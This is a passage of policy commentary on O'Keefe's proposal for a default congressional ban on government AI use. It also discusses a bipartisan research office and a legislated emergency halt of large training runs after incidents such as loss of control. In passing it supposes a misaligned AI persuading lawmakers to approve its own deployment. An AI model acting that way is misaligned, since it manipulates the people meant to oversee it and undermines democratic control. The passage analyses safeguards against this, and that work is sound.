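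Wedge amendments would do much less harm here, because if one split a plan's supporters and the bill failed, the ban would stay in place. An AI company, or a misaligned AI, that wanted the government to use its system would have to build a majority, which is usually harder than splitting one. Because it could still try to persuade members to approve a dangerous system, O'Keefe wants Congress to have its own AI research office, with separate staff for each party, so that members would not depend on the executive's account of the system.

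O'Keefe admits that a gridlocked Congress could keep the government from using AI that it needs. His exemptions only partly solve this serious problem. Lawmakers would also have to get the ban itself past the usual obstacles once, since opponents could filibuster it or offer wedge amendments.

His proposal does not cover private companies, but Congress could borrow its default for an emergency halt. A law passed in advance could stop the largest training runs automatically after a specified kind of incident, until Congress voted to let them resume. Opponents of the halt, rather than its supporters, would then need a majority. The vote on resuming should allow amendments, because companies losing money every day might otherwise accept almost any terms a single drafter wrote. The hardest part would be defining the trigger. If Congress required a halt after a loss of control, it would have to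 say what counts as one before anyone has an accepted way to measure it.
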